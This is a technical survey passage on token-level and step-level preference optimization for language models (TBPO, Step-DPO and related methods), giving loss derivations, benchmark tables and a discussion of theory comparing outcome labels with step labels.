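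TBPO fits its model by matching odds. Let $R_i^{\text{data}}$ be the odds against the chosen token in the annotators' preferences, and $R_i = e^{-m_i}$ the model's odds. For a strictly convex function $h$, the Bregman divergence between them is

$$B_h(R_i^{\text{data}} \,\|\, R_i) = h(R_i^{\text{data}}) - h(R_i) - h'(R_i)\,(R_i^{\text{data}} - R_i).$$

This is the gap between the curve $h$ and its tangent at $R_i$, measured at $R_i^{\text{data}}$. It is zero only when the two odds are equal. The annotators' odds for single tokens are unknown, but *TokenRatio* derives an equivalent loss without them:

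$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big(h'(R_i)\,R_i - h(R_i) - h'(1/R_i)\Big)\right], \qquad T = \min(T^w, T^l).$$

Each $h$ gives a different loss. The logistic choice is $h(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R \log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)\big]$, for which $h'(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{R}{1+R}$. The first two terms of the loss then add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+R_i)$, and subtracting $h'(1/R_i)$ adds the same amount again. The total is

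$$\log(1 + R_i) = -\log \sigma(d_i - \beta \log w_i).$$

With $w_i = 1$, this is the term that Oi and colleagues derive for each token in ADPO.

The complete losses still differ because ADPO sums over tokens, which gives long pairs more influence, while TBPO averages over them, so every pair has about the same influence. TBPO also drops the part of the longer response that extends past the end of the shorter one. Like POET's truncation, this can miss decisive evidence that comes at the end.

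The experiments in *TokenRatio* use settings that correspond to $h(R) = \tfrac{1}{4} R \log R$ rather than to the logistic loss. This gives a loss of $\tfrac{1}{4}(e^{-m_i} - m_i - 1)$ and a gradient weight of $\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + e^{-m_i})$. The table compares the weights for the four margins in the running example and for a very large one, with $w_i = 1$ and before averaging over tokens.

| Margin | Logistic weight | Weight in the TBPO experiments |
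|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 0.418 |
| −0.8 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| 1.7 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.250 |

Both losses start with a weight of 0.5, but the weight in the experimental loss never falls below 0.25, however large the margin. When annotators disagree about a pair, both losses have the same best margin, but with only one label per pair, the experimental loss keeps rewarding larger margins without limit. TBPO therefore continues to learn from pairs that have almost stopped affecting DPO, even more than ADPO does, which complicates any comparison between them.

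### TBPO's results and the value of the correction

The TBPO experiments trained two fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each for one pass over a version of UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. The main measure was the average score on six benchmarks: five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, and GSM8K. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Method | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
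|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 18.49 | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 34.87 | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 28.65 | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 34.42 | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 39.34 | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 39.04 | 70.50 | 79.22 |
| TBPO with $w_i = 1$ | – | – | 68.37 | 76.23 |

TBPO has the best averages for both models and leads by 4 to 5 points on GSM8K. The standard errors of the six scores imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average. The gains on Llama are therefore much larger than the noise from the choice of test questions. The lead over TIS-DPO on Mistral is less certain, and the two TBPO versions are indistinguishable.

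Fixing $w_i$ at 1 removed about half of TBPO's gain over DPO on Llama. The correction therefore seems useful, although this result comes from one model and apparently one run. Two corrections of different sizes helped equally, which is strange. A rough correction for the prefix may be enough, or the corrections may help for another reason, such as changing the size of the updates.

The run without the correction is also the closest thing to an outside test of ADPO's idea. It applied a separate loss to each token and beat DPO by 2.1 points on average and by 2.0 on GSM8K, about the same gain that Oi and colleagues found for ADPO on GSM8K. But it averaged over tokens and used the loss whose weights never vanish. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because BPO, which applies the same Bregman family to complete responses, scored below DPO on both models. However, the researchers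 had to reimplement BPO, and *TokenRatio* doesn't compare TBPO with ADPO.

Language models judged the conversation tests. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 70B gave TBPO-Q win rates of 73% against DPO, 66% against TDPO and 70% against TIS-DPO, apparently counting ties as half a win. A second judge gave slightly higher figures, and the two agreed on 71% of individual comparisons. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, TBPO's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses about 96% of the time, and DPO's did so about 87% of the time. This comparison was easy, since even the model without preference training won at least 86% of the time. TBPO's responses were shorter than those of the other methods, so a length bias in the judges is unlikely to explain its lead.

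Swapping the labels of 10% of the training pairs lowered Llama's average to 67.5% for TBPO-Q and 67.6% for TBPO-A. This removed roughly two thirds of TBPO's lead over DPO, though *TokenRatio* takes the result as a sign of robustness. The other methods were trained only on clean labels, so it is unclear whether the noise would have lowered their averages more.

Training took 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q and 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO and 5 hours 40 minutes for TIS-DPO, which trains two extra models. Both TBPO models are small and several years old. The most basic limit is that no annotator compared two tokens, so these experiments can show that the loss works but not that people's preferences follow the token-level model.

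### Pairs of steps after the same text

Comparing two continuations of the same text removes the need for a correction. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply this to mathematics, where a model can write its solution as a list of numbered steps. Each training example contains a problem $x$, some correct steps $z_{<k}$, a correct next step $z^w$ and an incorrect next step $z^l$. The loss is

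$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w \mid x, z_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w \mid x, z_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l \mid x, z_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l \mid x, z_{<k})}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with the correct steps added to the prompt. The partition function depends on the prompt and these steps, which are the same for both options, so it cancels exactly.

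The two cookie answers fit this format because they share every step before the final division. The label now applies directly to the division, so there is no need to infer which part of the answer was wrong.

The value of the shared text also cancels in the value equation used earlier, leaving the reward for the new step plus the value of the state it leads to. For the result to match the RLHF optimum, annotators would have to judge steps by how good the finished response could still become. Labelling steps "correct" or "incorrect" is a reasonable approximation of this in mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

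Lai and colleagues argue that DPO penalises the correct steps in a wrong answer because it rejects the whole answer. This is true of ordinary preference pairs, because two independently written solutions usually phrase even their correct steps differently, so the gradients on those steps don't cancel. Step-DPO's improvement therefore comes mainly from its data, and its preference model is still a single Bradley-Terry comparison.

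### Making step pairs

Lai and colleagues construct the pairs in three stages.

1. The model solves problems with known answers, starting each solution with "Step 1:", and the researchers keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
3. The model continues several times from the last correct step. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and use the first step of one of them as the chosen step.

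One of their problems asks for the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ has the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. Three correct steps reduce this to finding the remainder of −2505. The rejected fourth step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30, but the correct sum is 15. The chosen step divides by 12 instead and gets the right answer, 3.

A right final answer doesn't guarantee a correct step, because two errors can cancel, so some pairs need another check by a person or GPT-4. The chosen steps come from the model itself because it usually assigns a much lower probability to steps written by GPT-4 or a person, which makes them harder to learn. Locating the errors takes the most work, which ADPO and TBPO avoid by reusing existing labels for complete responses.

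The final dataset had about 10,000 pairs, and training took fewer than 500 updates. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K and MATH before and after Step-DPO. MATH is a test set of 5,000 competition problems.

| Starting model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | 51.7 → 53.2 | 88.2 → 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | 52.9 → 54.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
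| Qwen1.5 32B, fine-tuned | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2 57B, fine-tuned | 54.6 → 56.5 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2 72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

Every model's MATH score rose by 1.0 to 3.0 points from its own starting point, and the largest fine-tuned models gained the most. A single score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the fact that every score rose is more convincing than the smallest gains. Lai and colleagues also report that DPO brought only marginal gains on such problems and left models worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

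### Finding the wrong step without GPT-4

Most later work tries to reduce the work of labelling steps or to use more of each solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) objects that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. It instead trains a process reward model, without outside labels, to score each step, and uses the scores for the whole solution. *CPL* (2024) similarly argues that pairs built around the first error explore too few of the possible solutions. It adds an estimate of each step's advantage, so that pairs with larger differences in advantage can count for more.

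A common way to score a step is to complete the solution several times from that point and count how often the final answer is right. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a process reward model based on this idea to provide labels for a Step-DPO baseline, with at least eight sampled completions per step. Producing the labels takes computation instead of human time. The labels depend on how well the sampling model can finish a solution, so a correct but difficult step may look wrong.

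*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys several other sources of step pairs, including tree searches that explore many continuations and stronger language models that act as judges. It also describes an extension to agents, which carry out long tasks as a series of actions. CausalFlow changes one action at a time to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that action with a corrected version. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO instead generates an error at a step chosen in advance, so the error doesn't have to be located. These artificial errors may differ from those the model would make by itself.

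*GPO* (2025) gives theory and results for pairs with a shared beginning. It proves that if annotators rank two continuations by their advantage under the reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage, and normalises them. This is also the target policy in TBPO, but pairs with a shared beginning need no correction. The paper's version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. The two largest gains, both from 20.00% to 26.67%, could each come from solving as few as one or two more problems.

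Step pairs suit tasks in which a step can be clearly wrong. In conversation, an answer may be rejected because its tone is slightly off throughout, so there is no first error to find. Preference labels for complete responses remain the practical choice in such cases.

### When labels for complete responses are enough

Step labels are worth their extra cost only if they provide information that response labels can't. An early comparison suggested that they do. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on step labels and on outcome labels, using between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, then had each model pick the best of 500 solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. But part of the difference came from the quality of the outcome labels. Checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning, and outcome labels from a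 strong reward model worked noticeably better than labels from this check.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome labels are worse in principle than step labels. They describe a response as $H$ steps, each with its own reward. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total. Their method for outcome data fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then uses these estimates as if they were step labels.

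This could easily fail, because an estimate that is too high at one step and too low at another still gives the right total. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't keep cancelling if many responses pass through the same state. Responses can reach that state and continue from it in different ways, so each error before the state is paired with many different errors after it. For the totals to stay accurate, the errors on each side must be nearly constant across responses.

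The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the behaviour of the new policy. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. With $n$ responses and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error in the policy's estimated reward is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a constant times

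$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Standard methods for step labels also need data proportional to $C$, so outcome labels need more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. The bound allows the required data to grow with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, although real problems may need far less.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference labels and to the DPO loss itself. The bound for DPO includes an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 110,000 when $V$ is 5. The exponential dependence comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison between responses with very different rewards almost always has the same outcome and so gives little information about the size of the difference.

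The result is much weaker for language models that choose one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of 10 choices between two options, the choices in the data are random, and the new policy always produces the same response. If a state records only how many choices remain, each pair of state and action is at most twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so $C$ is 2. If a state records all previous choices, as the text of a response does, the last state and action together describe the whole response, so $C$ is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage reduces to coverage of complete responses in this case. For responses of hundreds of tokens, $C$ becomes so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

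But the same is true of the standard bounds for step labels, so this weakness doesn't show that step labels are better. The theory is most encouraging where different texts lead to effectively the same state. Many cookie answers reach "96 cookies, 16 people" in different words, and a model that treats them alike could learn about the final division from all of them. Only experiments can show whether trained networks do this well enough. The guarantees also cover only data collected before training.

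*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a chain of $n$ steps, step labels reduce the number of labelled solutions needed by a factor of $n/\ln n$, as long as no step is redundant. This factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The paper also reports measuring a factor of 6.7 for 20-step chains. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial differences. However, each solution then needs a label for every step, which for 20 steps means about three times as many judgements in total. Step labels therefore save effort only if a single step is much easier to judge than a whole solution.

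Jia and colleagues also examine rewards estimated by completing a response several times, as many process reward models do. They prove that using the advantage of any policy as the step reward preserves the best policy, while using the expected final reward, $Q$, may not. Suppose option X always earns a reward of 0.6. Option Y leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy that completes the responses chooses the 1 only 10% of the time. Adding up $Q$ over both steps gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for X and at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for Y, so X ranks higher even though Y can earn more. The advantage subtracts the value already expected before each step, so it ranks Y higher.

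When two steps are compared, a shared prefix also makes the choice between $Q$ and the advantage irrelevant, because the advantage subtracts the same value from $Q$ for both steps. In TBPO, the prefixes differ, so the choice changes the assumed preference.

The analysis by Jia and colleagues gives no special support to ADPO or TBPO. It keeps the sum over steps inside a single comparison, as DPO does, and its information about individual steps comes from the overlap between many responses. If outcome labels perform worse in practice, Jia and colleagues suspect the algorithms more than the labels. ADPO and TBPO may well be better algorithms for the same labels, but they have no additional information about where a response went wrong. Step-DPO has that information, so it is most useful when a dataset has too few overlapping responses to locate the error and individual steps are easy to check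 reliably.
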